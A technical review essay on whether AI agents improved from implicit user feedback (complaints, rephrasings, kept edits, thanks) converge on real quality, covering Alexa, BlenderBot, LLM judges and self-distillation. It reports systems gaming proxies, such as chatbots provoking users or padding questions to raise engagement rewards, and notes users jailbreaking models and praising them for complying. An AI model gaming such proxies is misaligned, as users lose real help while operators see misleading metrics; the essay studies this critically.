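# Learning from implicit user feedback without ground truth: do self-improving agent loops converge in production?

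## What a feedback-driven agent loop is and what convergence can mean

In a feedback-driven improvement loop, the operator of an AI agent repeatedly adjusts it based on what users do after each answer, such as rephrasing the question, complaining, keeping the agent's edit or closing the window. The operator collects these reactions, changes the agent to get more of the favorable ones, and deploys it to the next users. Nobody supplies the correct answer. This approach is appealing because reactions come free with every session, while expert review is slow and expensive. It remains unclear what agent such a loop eventually produces and whether that agent is good for its users.

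### Agent, harness and loop

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools over several steps to carry out a user's request. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call as the simplest case, an agent with one step and no outside action. The *harness* is everything around the model that shapes the agent's behaviour, including prompts, memory, tools, checks and control code. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) also counts the logic that passes work from one model call to another. Engineers summarise this as "agent = model + harness", a formula that a series of LangChain articles by Trivedy popularised in early 2026, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026). *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the documentation of Anthropic's coding tool, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. An operator can try to improve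 an agent by changing either part. Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Editing a prompt or adding a check leaves the weights unchanged but may change the behaviour just as much.

An *improvement loop* is the repeated cycle of serving users, collecting feedback, updating the agent and serving again. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes one full cycle at NVIDIA, whose internal assistant serves more than 30,000 employees, and divides it into monitoring, analysis, planning and execution. Over three months, the team logged 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down ratings and tracked repeated queries and abandoned sessions. It then looked for the component at fault. In one case, an employee had asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada gives, and the router, which picks a specialist module for each question, had chosen the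 module for public holidays instead of the one for company policy. An LLM judge, a language model that scores or classifies another model's work, flagged 140 possible misroutings of this kind, of which 32 were real. That is fewer than one in four, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's crediting the judge with detecting routing errors at a rate of 77%. The team added the 32 corrections to its training examples and trained a much smaller router, which matched the old one's 96% accuracy and cut routing time from 0.26 seconds to 0.08.

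Many loops cannot produce a figure like that 96%. Shukla and colleagues could compute it because subject-matter experts had corrected the examples, which gave them *ground truth*, an independent record of whether the agent's work was correct. A benchmark's answer key is also ground truth, and a coding agent's test suite serves a similar purpose. *AskALCF* (2026) cites DSPy and GEPA, two systems that optimise prompts or whole language-model programs against an evaluation objective of this kind. AskALCF itself is a support agent for users of a supercomputing centre. Experts supply its ground truth by writing down the right route for a query and their reasons. A change goes live only if the cases it targets improve and a set of control cases stays stable.

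Without experts or tests, the operator is left with *implicit feedback*, which is user behaviour read as a judgement of the agent's work even though the user did not give a rating. Explicit ratings are too rare to fill the gap. At about 2,000 queries a week, NVIDIA's 1,224 ratings cover roughly one query in twenty. Behaviour is more plentiful but ambiguous. An employee who asks about vacation days and then closes the window may have found the number or given up, and the log entry is the same in both cases. Implicit feedback also makes new versions harder to test. With an answer key, an engineer can score a new version overnight on last month's questions. With implicit feedback, a new answer has no user reaction to score until it is deployed, because last month's users reacted to the old answers.

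*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "self-improvement" for loops that run without ongoing human annotation and build each round on the one before. NVIDIA's expert-corrected cycle doesn't meet that definition. A loop that updates automatically on user reactions can meet it, and so can one that uses the model's grades of its own work instead of user feedback. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) notes a weakness in self-grading, which is that a model's expressed certainty may not match its correctness.

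### From search clicks to Alexa

Search engines faced the problem first. People rarely rate search results, but every search records which links they clicked. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims argued that a click is not an absolute measure of a page's relevance, since users seldom look far down the list. Three ranking methods of substantially different quality had drawn clicks at almost the same average position. Clicks do carry relative information, though, because someone who skips the second link and clicks the third probably prefers the third. Joachims turned such pairs into training data, opened his search engine to about 20 researchers and students, and trained a ranking function on 260 of their queries. He then merged the learned ranking with Google's into one list, so that users could not tell which link came from which engine. Users clicked more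 of the learned ranking's links on 29 queries and more of Google's on 13. The sample was small and came from one university department, but the principle held up, and researchers went on to correct for the effect of a link's position on clicks. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) does this by giving more weight to clicks in positions where users seldom look.

Amazon applied the idea to its voice assistant Alexa. In *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019) noticed that users often correct the system's errors themselves: when Alexa cannot find "maj and dragons", some of them try again with "play imagine dragons". The team divided three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers into sessions, with at most 45 seconds between consecutive requests. It modelled them as an absorbing Markov chain,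 which gives the probability of moving from one request to another until the session reaches an end state. A session counted as a failure if the user interrupted with "stop" or gave up after an error, and as a success otherwise. For a request A, the system scored each candidate replacement B by multiplying how often sessions that began at A reached B, after any number of tries, by how often B led straight to success. If the best B scored higher than A itself, Alexa silently substituted it. The system updated its list of substitutions daily. In an A/B test, which splits users at random between two versions, rewriting cut the defect rate by more than 30%, and three months after release the rewrites that significantly helped outnumbered those that hurt by 11.8 to 1. A trained model detected defects from the user's words and Alexa's reply, so these results depend on that model. Human annotators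 also checked 5,679 rewrites and put their accuracy at 93.4%, and they kept checking samples every week after launch.

### The target and the proxy

Later loops, such as real-time reinforcement learning at Cursor, which makes a code editor, and an improvement loop at Salesforce, use a language-model agent where Alexa had a table of rewrites. All of these loops have a target and a proxy. The *target*, U(agent), is how well the agent serves its users' needs, which is what the operator wants to raise. The *proxy*, R(agent), is a quantity that the operator computes from feedback and sees every day. The loop raises R in place of U, which exists whether or not anybody measures it.

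R can rise while U falls in ordinary situations, such as when someone gets useless search results and has to search again. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave users in an experiment very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, because people had to keep trying, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%, because the advertisements looked good compared with the results. Bing's executives measured progress by query share and revenue, so the bug looked like a success by those measures, and a loop that used queries per user as its R would have kept it.

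Treating fewer queries per session as better is also unreliable, because the user may have either found the answer sooner or given up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend reducing queries only if the user completes the task, but the log does not record completion. They preferred to measure sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied people come back.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) recounts that Skalse and colleagues in 2022 called a proxy safe from this problem *unhackable*, meaning that raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. In the notation above, U(new) ≥ U(old) whenever R(new) > R(old). Queries per user fails this test because a single bug can raise it while lowering the true reward.

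Consider a hypothetical support agent at an online shop that looks up orders, arranges returns and issues refunds. It handles 10,000 sessions a week and solves the customer's problem in 8,000 of them, so U is 0.80, but the operator cannot see that figure. Suppose R is the share of sessions without a complaint, and after an update 100 fewer sessions a week end in one, so R rises by one percentage point. The agent may now solve 100 problems a week that it used to fail to solve, which would raise U to 0.81. The same drop in complaints would also occur if the agent still failed in 2,000 sessions but 100 more customers left without complaining, and U would then still be 0.80.

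### Three meanings of convergence

Engineers use "converged" loosely. *Qualixar OS* (2026) counts a task as converged once its score reaches 0.8. By that rule, six out of ten tasks converged in a small trial of a self-improvement loop, even though the mean score fell from 0.564 to 0.519 over three iterations. The decline was not statistically significant, and the paper reports the trial as a negative result. A score can reach a threshold without settling, and a claim that a loop has settled needs to specify what has settled.

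*Update convergence* means that the loop stops making material changes to the agent. *Proxy convergence* means that R stops rising. *Target convergence* means that the agent's target value U is within ε of U*, the highest U of any version the operator could build (U* − U(agent) ≤ ε). The operator fixes the tolerance ε in advance. If U* is 0.90 for the invented support agent, because some customers want things that no agent could grant, and ε is 0.02, target convergence requires a U of at least 0.88. At 0.80, the agent has not converged on the target, even if it stopped changing long ago.

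Update convergence is easy to achieve. A loop stops updating if its operator cancels the project, if its approval rule is so strict that no change ever passes, or if it has no new changes to propose. When the model decides when to stop, the stopping point may have little to do with quality. In the experiments in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), Claude stopped at once and GPT-4o went on elaborating for 101 iterations. Some of the changes that models committed brought no detectable gain in behaviour, and every model treated a single generated conversation as decisive, without allowing for chance variation in its tests.

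A loop can also keep changing the agent when what users want stays the same. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happened in Alexa, using the misheard request "play theme". The original system learned to rewrite it as "play team by lorde". Customers got their song and stopped rephrasing, so the rewrite removed the feedback that had justified it, and "play theme" began to look in the logs like a request that worked. The system dropped the rewrite, customers started rephrasing again, and after enough rephrasings it relearned the rewrite. The repaired system recorded rewrites separately from customers' own words and weighted them by whether rewritten requests did better than untouched ones. Over nearly six weeks of A/B testing in six languages, it cut defects by 23% to 31% relative to the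 original.

Proxy convergence is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of it is arithmetic. A share of sessions cannot exceed 100%, and a quantity that never falls and has a ceiling must level off. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compares this to an exam marked out of 100, where a student can gain no more than the marks not yet earned. Its formal account of diminishing returns depends on a bounded score. The paper also predicts a plateau for scores without a ceiling, but does not prove it, and warns that a system may push such a score up while real quality degrades. An operator should therefore expect R to flatten whether the loop is good or bad.

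Even if every update before the plateau improved R, the system can end up worse at the real task. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for programs on a benchmark with a time limit. The measured score counts the tasks a program solves within the limit, and the true score counts those it would solve given unlimited time. The proof constructs a series of updates that each raise the measured score and lower the true one, until the measured score has risen from 0 to k and the true score has fallen from 2k to k. With k = 10, the program solves ten more tasks within the limit but can no longer solve ten of the original twenty at all, as if each update had sped up one solution and broken another. The construction needs no adversary and no self-reference, only a measurement that misses part of what matters. The paper recommends occasional re-evaluation with a larger time budget, but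 an operator who has only user reactions has no larger budget to switch to.

Convergence on R would amount to convergence on U if two further conditions held. Every version that serves users better would also have to score higher on R, and the loop would have to reach the version with the highest R without stalling before it. The first condition failed in the Bing bug. Alexa's loop oscillated, repeatedly abandoning a rewrite its customers wanted. Checking the first condition requires measuring U independently of the log of reactions, because R is computed from that log.

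## Choosing which user behaviour to count as feedback

An operator who has only the session log must decide which entries count for or against the agent, and that choice defines the proxy R. Suppose a customer of the invented support agent asks where her refund is, receives an answer, asks again in different words, types "ok thanks" and closes the window. The session is a failure if the operator counts the rephrased request, a success if the operator counts the thank-you, and neither if the operator counts only the exit.

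### The candidate signals

The same seven kinds of user behaviour recur in work on deployed assistants. Each can occur for reasons that have little to do with how well the agent did its job.

| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up complaint | The user calls the answer wrong or useless | Next message, or days later if the failure shows late | Anger at a late parcel or a shop rule |
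| Rephrased request | The user did not get what they asked for | Usually within a minute | A new request that resembles the old one |
| Correction | A specific error, often with its remedy | Next message | A change of mind, or a detail the user had left out |
| Kept or reverted edit | Whether the agent's work was worth keeping | Minutes for a revert, weeks for lasting use | Nobody checked the edit, or the project changed |
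| Abandonment | The user stopped before finishing | After a timeout | The user found the answer and left |
| Length of conversation | How much the user interacted | End of the session | A hard task, or repeated failure |
| Thanks | Approval at that moment | Usually the last message | Politeness, or trust in a promise the agent then breaks |

A correction is the most informative of these because it often contains the right answer, but users also make corrections in the ordinary course of work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. In the sessions with Claude Code, developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts. Yet an LLM judge gave 87.5% of all sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. A loop that penalised every correction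 would penalise many sessions that ended well.

Rephrasing, which Alexa's engineers relied on, is harder to interpret in a chat than in a voice command. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) compared what people typed next with their own reports of whether the previous answer had dissatisfied them. One ChatGPT user marked a list of ten unusual uses for a brick as dissatisfying, but had replied to it with "5 more", which could suggest that they liked the list. A Japanese user told the assistant that it had the wrong television programme in mind, but did not mark that answer as dissatisfying.

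Whether users keep an edit looks like a more objective signal, since it reflects what they do rather than what they say. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote reached the developers' commits (saved versions of a project), and developers deleted 29.8%. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines when it wrote practically all of the committed code, and 55.9% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure could mean better code or less scrutiny. Their security scan is consistent with less scrutiny but doesn't prove it. The almost fully agent-written commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for the shared ones.

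The answer also depends on how long the operator waits. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) re-examines an earlier study of how soon developers modified code written by agents and by people. The two rates were almost identical in the first 14 days. Agent code lasted longer over the whole period, but only if the researchers counted each pull request (a proposed set of changes) once, and only for agents that worked under human supervision. Including third-party code that people had copied into their projects raised the share of modified human lines from 30.1% to 50.3%. An operator who updates an agent every week can't wait months for a signal that depends so much on how the code is counted, so in practice they will treat code as kept if it isn't reverted within a few days.

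Abandonment is as ambiguous as the NVIDIA employee's closed window, and it can also be missing from the data. SWE-chat contains only sessions that the logging tool captured, and their average success score was 73.2. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if another 20% of all sessions were abandoned, went unrecorded and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 58.6.

A longer conversation can be a good or a bad sign, depending on the product. Google wanted long conversations from a Google Assistant feature that chatted about animals. *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Ryu and colleagues, 2022) reports a live test from December 2021 and January 2022 in which the best new version held conversations 30% longer than the existing one. At a shop's help desk, the same increase would probably mean that customers were struggling to get refunds.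 The new version also drew 112% more refusals, such as "no", because it made more suggestions. Counting each "no" as a failure would have ruled out the version that users liked best, which drew 32% more thanks and praise and 18% fewer phrases such as "stop" or "shut up".

Thanks and insults have clearer meanings, but in that test they were about a tenth as common as other replies. Users can also thank an agent before they know whether it did the task. A customer who reads "your refund is on its way" from the invented support agent will thank it today and learn only next week that it never issued the refund.

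### What chatbots did when developers optimised these signals

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, compared several signals on the same chatbot, which makes their experiment unusually useful despite its age. They took 3.1 million replies that BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta, sent to the public between August 2022 and January 2023. For each signal, they labelled a reply good or bad according to what the user did next, and trained a classifier to predict that label from the conversation so far. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies at each turn, and the classifier picked the one it scored highest.

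Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with those of the original chatbot. An LLM judge labelled undesirable behaviour, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time. In the table, net preference is the percentage of comparisons the new replies won minus the percentage they lost.

| What the classifier predicted | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
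|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original chatbot) | n/a | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| The user replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| The user writes at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
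| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Selecting for any reply produced the most controversial chatbot and no gain in preference. Pang and colleagues suspect that this chatbot provoked people into answering once more. Selecting for long replies produced the largest gain in preference but made the chatbot less friendly, plausibly because an angry user can easily write 20 words. Selecting for joy halved the controversial replies. Every signal made the chatbot ask more questions. Only the gains for long replies and for joy were significant at the 5% level. The team never collected another round of user reactions to the new versions, so the side effects in the table come from a single step of optimisation.

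Explicit votes may be too scarce to solve these problems. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained separate chatbots on different rewards, all drawn from the same 14,232 logged exchanges, and paid participants to chat with the bots and rate them. The instructions told people to vote individual messages up or down, but they seldom did, and the votes were too few to train on well. Summed over five seven-point scales, the chatbot trained on votes scored 13.00, while the one trained on the sentiment in users' messages scored 15.40. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is suggestive at best. But people seldom voted even when instructed to, so an operator whose users have no such instructions may also get too few votes.

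The same experiment shows which signals are easiest to game. One reward counted the chatbot's own questions. Without a penalty for straying from ordinary language, a chatbot trained on a mix of rewards including this one asked a question every turn and padded each message to the maximum of 30 tokens, producing lines such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, a chatbot trained on question-asking alone had the second-best rating, 14.71. An agent can ask questions without the user's cooperation. Sentiment at least requires the user to write something, though BlenderBot's provocations show that this requirement gives little protection.

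### How an LLM judge finds feedback in a transcript

Most complaints and corrections are free text, so the operator needs software to find them. Keyword lists are easy to build but error-prone. In the study of code survival, a search for the string "auth", meant to find security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that coding agents add to their commits. These false matches raised the apparent share of preventive changes in agent code to 29.7%.

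An LLM judge instead receives the conversation, a list of feedback categories with examples, and an answer format. It labels each user message after the first, and ordinary code turns the labels into a score. Some prompts ask for one verdict on the whole session. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) includes a prompt of this kind for coding agents, in which the judge decides whether the user was satisfied by the end, based on tone, gratitude and whether the agent solved the problem. The detector in *TRACE* (2026) also receives the agent's tool calls. It looks for direct signs such as a thumbs-down, a tool error or an abandoned session, and indirect ones such as repetition or negative sentiment. It outputs a yes or no with a confidence score, and a second agent looks for the cause in sessions that score above a threshold.

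*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) is the most detailed test of this kind of extraction. It uses two public collections of conversations: LMSYS, where people mostly came to try out and compare models, and WildChat, where people got free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs. Besides praise, its scheme has four negative categories, in which the user rephrases the request, points out an error without correcting it, points out and corrects an error, or asks for something the answer left out.

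The researchers hand-labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Negative feedback was common, especially late in a conversation, and praise was rare. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback. From the fifth message onwards, 24 of 25 did in LMSYS and 85 of 86 in WildChat. These counts seem inconsistent with the paper's accuracy tables. One table implies that about two thirds of the messages contained feedback, while another, which separates praise from criticism, implies only about a quarter. Feedback was therefore frequent, but the paper doesn't establish a precise rate.

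Liu and colleagues then gave the task to GPT-4o-mini. Of the messages it flagged as feedback, 61% were feedback (precision), and it found 36% of all the feedback (recall). An older prompt had higher precision (76%) but lower recall (27%). A newer model would probably do better, but some messages are hard even for people to classify. Two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message was feedback at all and 0.60 on its exact category, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

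Praise turned out to be a poor training signal. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones in both LMSYS and WildChat. In LMSYS they were also the least specific and least demanding, and many came from people who were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and praised it when it gave in. In WildChat, praise tended to follow good, concrete requests. Praise can therefore indicate good requests in one product and poor ones in another, depending on who the users are.

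Agreement between a judge and human readers shows only that they interpret the words alike. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) reports that manual review matched an LLM's satisfaction scores in over 87% of cases, but the reviewers, too, treated thanks as satisfaction and error reports as dissatisfaction. Saito and colleagues used a harder test, comparing detectors with the users' own reports. They scored each detector by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average precision across all thresholds. Users were dissatisfied before 17.8% of the English messages, so random guessing would score 17.8%. The best detector reached about 33%. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% when it saw only the user's message and 19.9% when it also saw the preceding answer, apparently because it mistook ordinary changes of topic for displeasure. The English data come from only 107 conversations,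 so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the small sample is not enough to explain the gap between 33% and a perfect score of 100%.

### What the detector shows the invented shop

We can calculate how such errors affect R for the invented support agent. Suppose customers complain after 30% of its 2,000 weekly failures and, because they are angry about something else, after 2% of its 8,000 successes. The detector catches 80% of complaints and wrongly flags 5% of all other sessions.

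| | Sessions | Complaints | Complaints flagged | Other sessions flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2,000 | 600 | 480 | 70 | 550 |
| Successes | 8,000 | 160 | 128 | 392 | 520 |
| All | 10,000 | 760 | 608 | 462 | 1,070 |

Of the 1,070 flagged sessions, 550 are failures, so almost half of the flags are wrong. The other 1,450 failures, 72.5% of the total, never reach the operator. Most of the wrong flags come from the 7,840 successful sessions without a complaint, because even a small error rate across that many sessions produces many wrong flags.

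A better detector would fix only part of this. One that caught every complaint and flagged nothing else would raise 760 flags, and 79% of them would be right, but it would still miss 70% of the failures because those customers said nothing. The assumed 80% recall is also generous. With the 36% recall that Liu and colleagues measured and the same 5% false-positive rate, only 39% of the flags would be right and the detector would miss 86% of the failures.

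Flags also give the loop only a weak signal of improvement. A failure has a 27.5% chance of a flag (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05) and a success has a 6.5% chance (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05), so turning one failure into a success lowers the expected number of flags by 0.21. If an update solves 100 more problems a week, which is a real gain for customers, the expected number of flags falls by 21, but the weekly total typically varies by about 30 by chance alone. This assumes that customers keep complaining at the same rate, which an update can also change.

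### When training on the feedback helped

Even when a complaint is detected correctly, training on it may not improve the model. Liu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, replace answers that had drawn negative feedback. It wrote one set of replacements from the original request alone and another after seeing the old answer and the complaint. As a control, they also had it rewrite randomly chosen answers from scratch. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 rewritten conversations per condition.

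On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, the complaints raised scores in three of four comparisons with the random control. Vicuna trained on WildChat scored 6.86 with them and 6.19 without. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder, the complaints lowered scores in all four comparisons, and Vicuna scored 23.4, down from 26.0 before any training. Training towards praised answers and away from criticised ones, which uses only the direction of the feedback, gave mixed results and lowered Vicuna's WildBench score with both datasets.

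One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to anticipate unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely. Their comparison of the rewritten answers supports this, because an answer that anticipates a complaint looks odd to a reader who doesn't know about the complaint. On LMSYS, a scoring model given the user's complaint rated the complaint-informed answer above the one written from scratch 48% of the time. When it was given only the original request, that fell to 19%.

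Another possibility is that the answers were better and the scoring was at fault, since GPT-4 graded both benchmarks.

### Could an LLM judge replace the users?

If judges can grade answers, an operator might use a judge's grades as the whole signal instead of user behaviour. Grading would be fast, and every answer would get a grade, even when the user leaves without giving feedback. Whether this works depends on what the judge has to predict.

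Customers' apparent satisfaction can be a poor guide to whether the agent succeeded. *GAUGE* (2026) reports a test on 150 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers and a program that checks whether the agent completed the task. Three people rated how satisfied the customer seemed, and two LLM judges agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Apparent satisfaction had almost no relation to success, with a correlation of −0.15. A different check, which assessed whether the agent had resolved the task under the service's policy, did much better. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% were failures, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. For the invented shop, a judge that checks whether the refund went out would be more useful than one that estimates the customer's mood.

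Real users are harder to predict than simulated ones. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) found that judges were unreliable at predicting which outputs would satisfy real users of a personalised research assistant, and that showing them three or six examples did not help. Paid human raters also failed to predict what the public would like. They gave their highest scores to the version of Google's animal bot that did worst with the public, where it drew 27% more negative feedback than the old version. Cohen and colleagues think the raters judged each reply on its own and missed how dull the conversation had become.

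Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that judges miss exactly the improvements that a model needs user feedback to make. They planted errors themselves so that they would know the right answers. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests, mostly in mathematics and software, and had Gemini 3 Flash write four versions of each answer, each with one error of a different kind, such as a reversed condition or a missing crucial detail. Gemini also wrote a simulated user complaint about each error. Other runs then tried to repair the 2,000 damaged answers with and without the complaint.

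With the complaint, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of the answers, up from 86.3% without it, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 77.9%, up from 42.7%. In a smaller trial, even a bare statement that something was wrong raised the repair rate by 3 to 10 percentage points. But when a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared Flash's two repairs side by side, it preferred the one made without the complaint in 37.8% of cases and the one made with it in 27.2%, and the rest were ties. Some of that preference is legitimate, because both versions were often correct. But when only the version made with the complaint had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time.

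When the judge compared an original answer with a copy containing the planted errors, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It did worse when the two versions also differed in wording and layout, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs that stylistic changes swayed it.

In a test of where judges are weakest, Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of repairs by Qwen3-8B in which only the repair informed by the complaint was correct. Flash chose correctly in 87.7% of the cases where it had been able to repair the same answer without the complaint, but in only 72.2% of the cases where it had needed the complaint. This is probably because a model that cannot find an error on its own also has trouble recognizing when a repair has fixed it.

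The judge is still right 72.2% of the time, so the result is a reason to distrust judges on certain cases but not to discard them. The simulated complaints were also better than most real ones, since the model that wrote them knew what the error was. The judge did worse in real conversations, choosing the complaint-informed repair in only 34% of the cases where only that repair had addressed Flash's problem. That figure is uncertain because another LLM decided which repairs had addressed the complaint, and its agreement with human annotators was low (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 on the planted errors). The experiments revised answers one at a time and trained no model, so they leave open whether Liu and colleagues' disappointing benchmark scores came from poor feedback or poor grading.

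Real complaints also need sorting before an operator can assume that other users share them. When the researchers screened real feedback for points that would apply to every user with the same question, only 47.9% passed. Much of the rest was personal, like the request to make a pasta recipe vegan. An operator could let a judge do that sorting and check finished tasks against the shop's records. It is riskier to let the judge overrule a complaint because the answer looks fine, since the judge is least reliable on errors the agent could not have found without its users.

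## Turning user reactions into changes to the agent

After detecting a user's reaction, an operator still has to turn it into a change to the agent. Suppose a customer asks the support agent whether she can return opened headphones. The agent explains the returns policy for shoes, and she replies, "I asked about headphones." Her reply contains a verdict (the answer was wrong) and a correction (it should have covered headphones). The operator can update the agent from this reply in four ways, which differ in how much of the reply they use.

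| Route | What the operator needs | What her reply becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward | A judge that scores each turn | A score of −1 for the whole answer |
| Self-distillation | Her message and the model's word-by-word probabilities | A separate push, up or down, for each word of the answer |
| Rewrites and user-specific rewards | A model that can revise the answer, or a record of what she likes | A pair of answers, one marked as better |
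| Harness edits | Transcripts and an editor, ideally with a way to rerun the task | A new instruction or check, such as confirming the product first |

Harness edits leave the model's weights alone, and the other routes change them.

Most experiments with these methods either train once on old conversations or repeat the cycle with language models playing the users. They can show that reactions contain usable information, but not that the loop converges in production. A single round of training can't show whether repeated rounds would settle or go wrong. Simulated users keep to the preferences in their prompts, while real customers change what they ask for and how they complain.

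### One score for each turn

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a personal agent while its owner uses it. After each of the agent's actions, a judge model scores the action +1, 0 or −1 based on what happened next, such as the user's reply or a tool's output. The system runs the judge several times and takes the majority score. A reply such as "that worked" should score +1 and a repeated request −1. The judge runs on its own server, so users do not wait for it.

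Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The simplest version, REINFORCE, changes the model's weights θ after an answer y to a conversation x as follows:

Δθ ∝ r · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here r is the score and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. A score of +1 raises the probability, −1 lowers it, and 0 leaves it unchanged. Practical versions replace r with an *advantage*, which measures how much better the answer did than expected. GRPO, a common method, samples several answers to the same request, subtracts their average score from each answer's score, and divides by the standard deviation. An operator cannot get scores for several answers from customers' reactions alone, because a customer normally sees only one answer to each request.

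A single score also doesn't show where an answer went wrong. If the reply about shoes is 150 words long, a score of −1 makes all 150 less likely, including the greeting and the correct return address. Greetings also appear in answers that score well, so over many sessions the penalty should concentrate on the real mistakes, but this takes a lot of data.

Turn-by-turn scores are still better than one score at the end of a long task. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that adding the judge's votes to a final pass-or-fail reward raised the result from 0.19 to 0.25 for tool-using agents and from 0.31 to 0.33 for agents that operate a graphical interface. But both tests had a correctness check at the end, which the operator of a support agent would lack.

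Behaviour such as clicking, copying or skipping is harder to score than a written reply. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards learned from these actions. A user who copies an answer probably found it useful, but the data contain no definite negatives, because not copying an answer doesn't necessarily mean rejecting it. Answers also differ in *feedback propensity*, the probability that a user reacts visibly to a given outcome. To correct for these problems, the paper sorts the samples into four hidden groups and trains the reward model with an objective that is unbiased in theory. Its experiments use benchmark datasets, whereas Cursor's real-time reinforcement learning trains on rewards from live users.

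### Using the content of the reply

The customer's correction contains more information than −1, and a language model can often use it. If the support agent reads "I asked about headphones" and tries again, it will probably get the answer right. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to create a training signal. The method is called *self-distillation* because the model learns from a better-informed copy of itself.

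The method starts with a conversation x, the model's answer y and the user's follow-up o. The researchers put the follow-up into the prompt, labelled as a future user message that should guide the answer. They then go through the old answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and compare the probability the model gives each token with and without the follow-up:

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

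Here y_i is the i-th token and y_<i is everything before it. Training lowers the probability of tokens that the follow-up makes less likely, where A_i is negative, and raises the probability of tokens that it makes more likely. The model scores the old answer twice at this stage and doesn't write a new one.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet," and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.60, but gives it 0.06 once the complaint is added to its context. Then A_i is log(0.06/0.60), or −2.3, which strongly discourages continuing the sentence. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.90 to 0.95, its A_i is +0.05. Training therefore discourages the surplus words and leaves the answer intact, whereas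 a score of −1 would have discouraged both.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that treating A_i as an advantage in reinforcement learning gives, on average, the same gradient as moving the model's predictions towards those of the copy that has seen the follow-up. The copy stays fixed during each update, so only the model moves.

When a user changes the subject, for instance by asking for 27 × 4 after receiving a draft email, the values of A_i stay close to zero and the model hardly changes. The operator therefore doesn't need a separate detector to remove irrelevant messages. But the method learns nothing from a user who closes the window, because it needs a next message.

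The method can also learn too much from a message that was not a complaint. In another example from the paper, a user asks for an email to be rewritten in a formal tone, and the method penalises words such as "Hey" and "Quick". The user may have been happy with the draft until they decided to send it to someone else. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that much real feedback is also personal. Without further safeguards, one customer's request for a vegan recipe would make the model less likely to suggest cheese to any customer.

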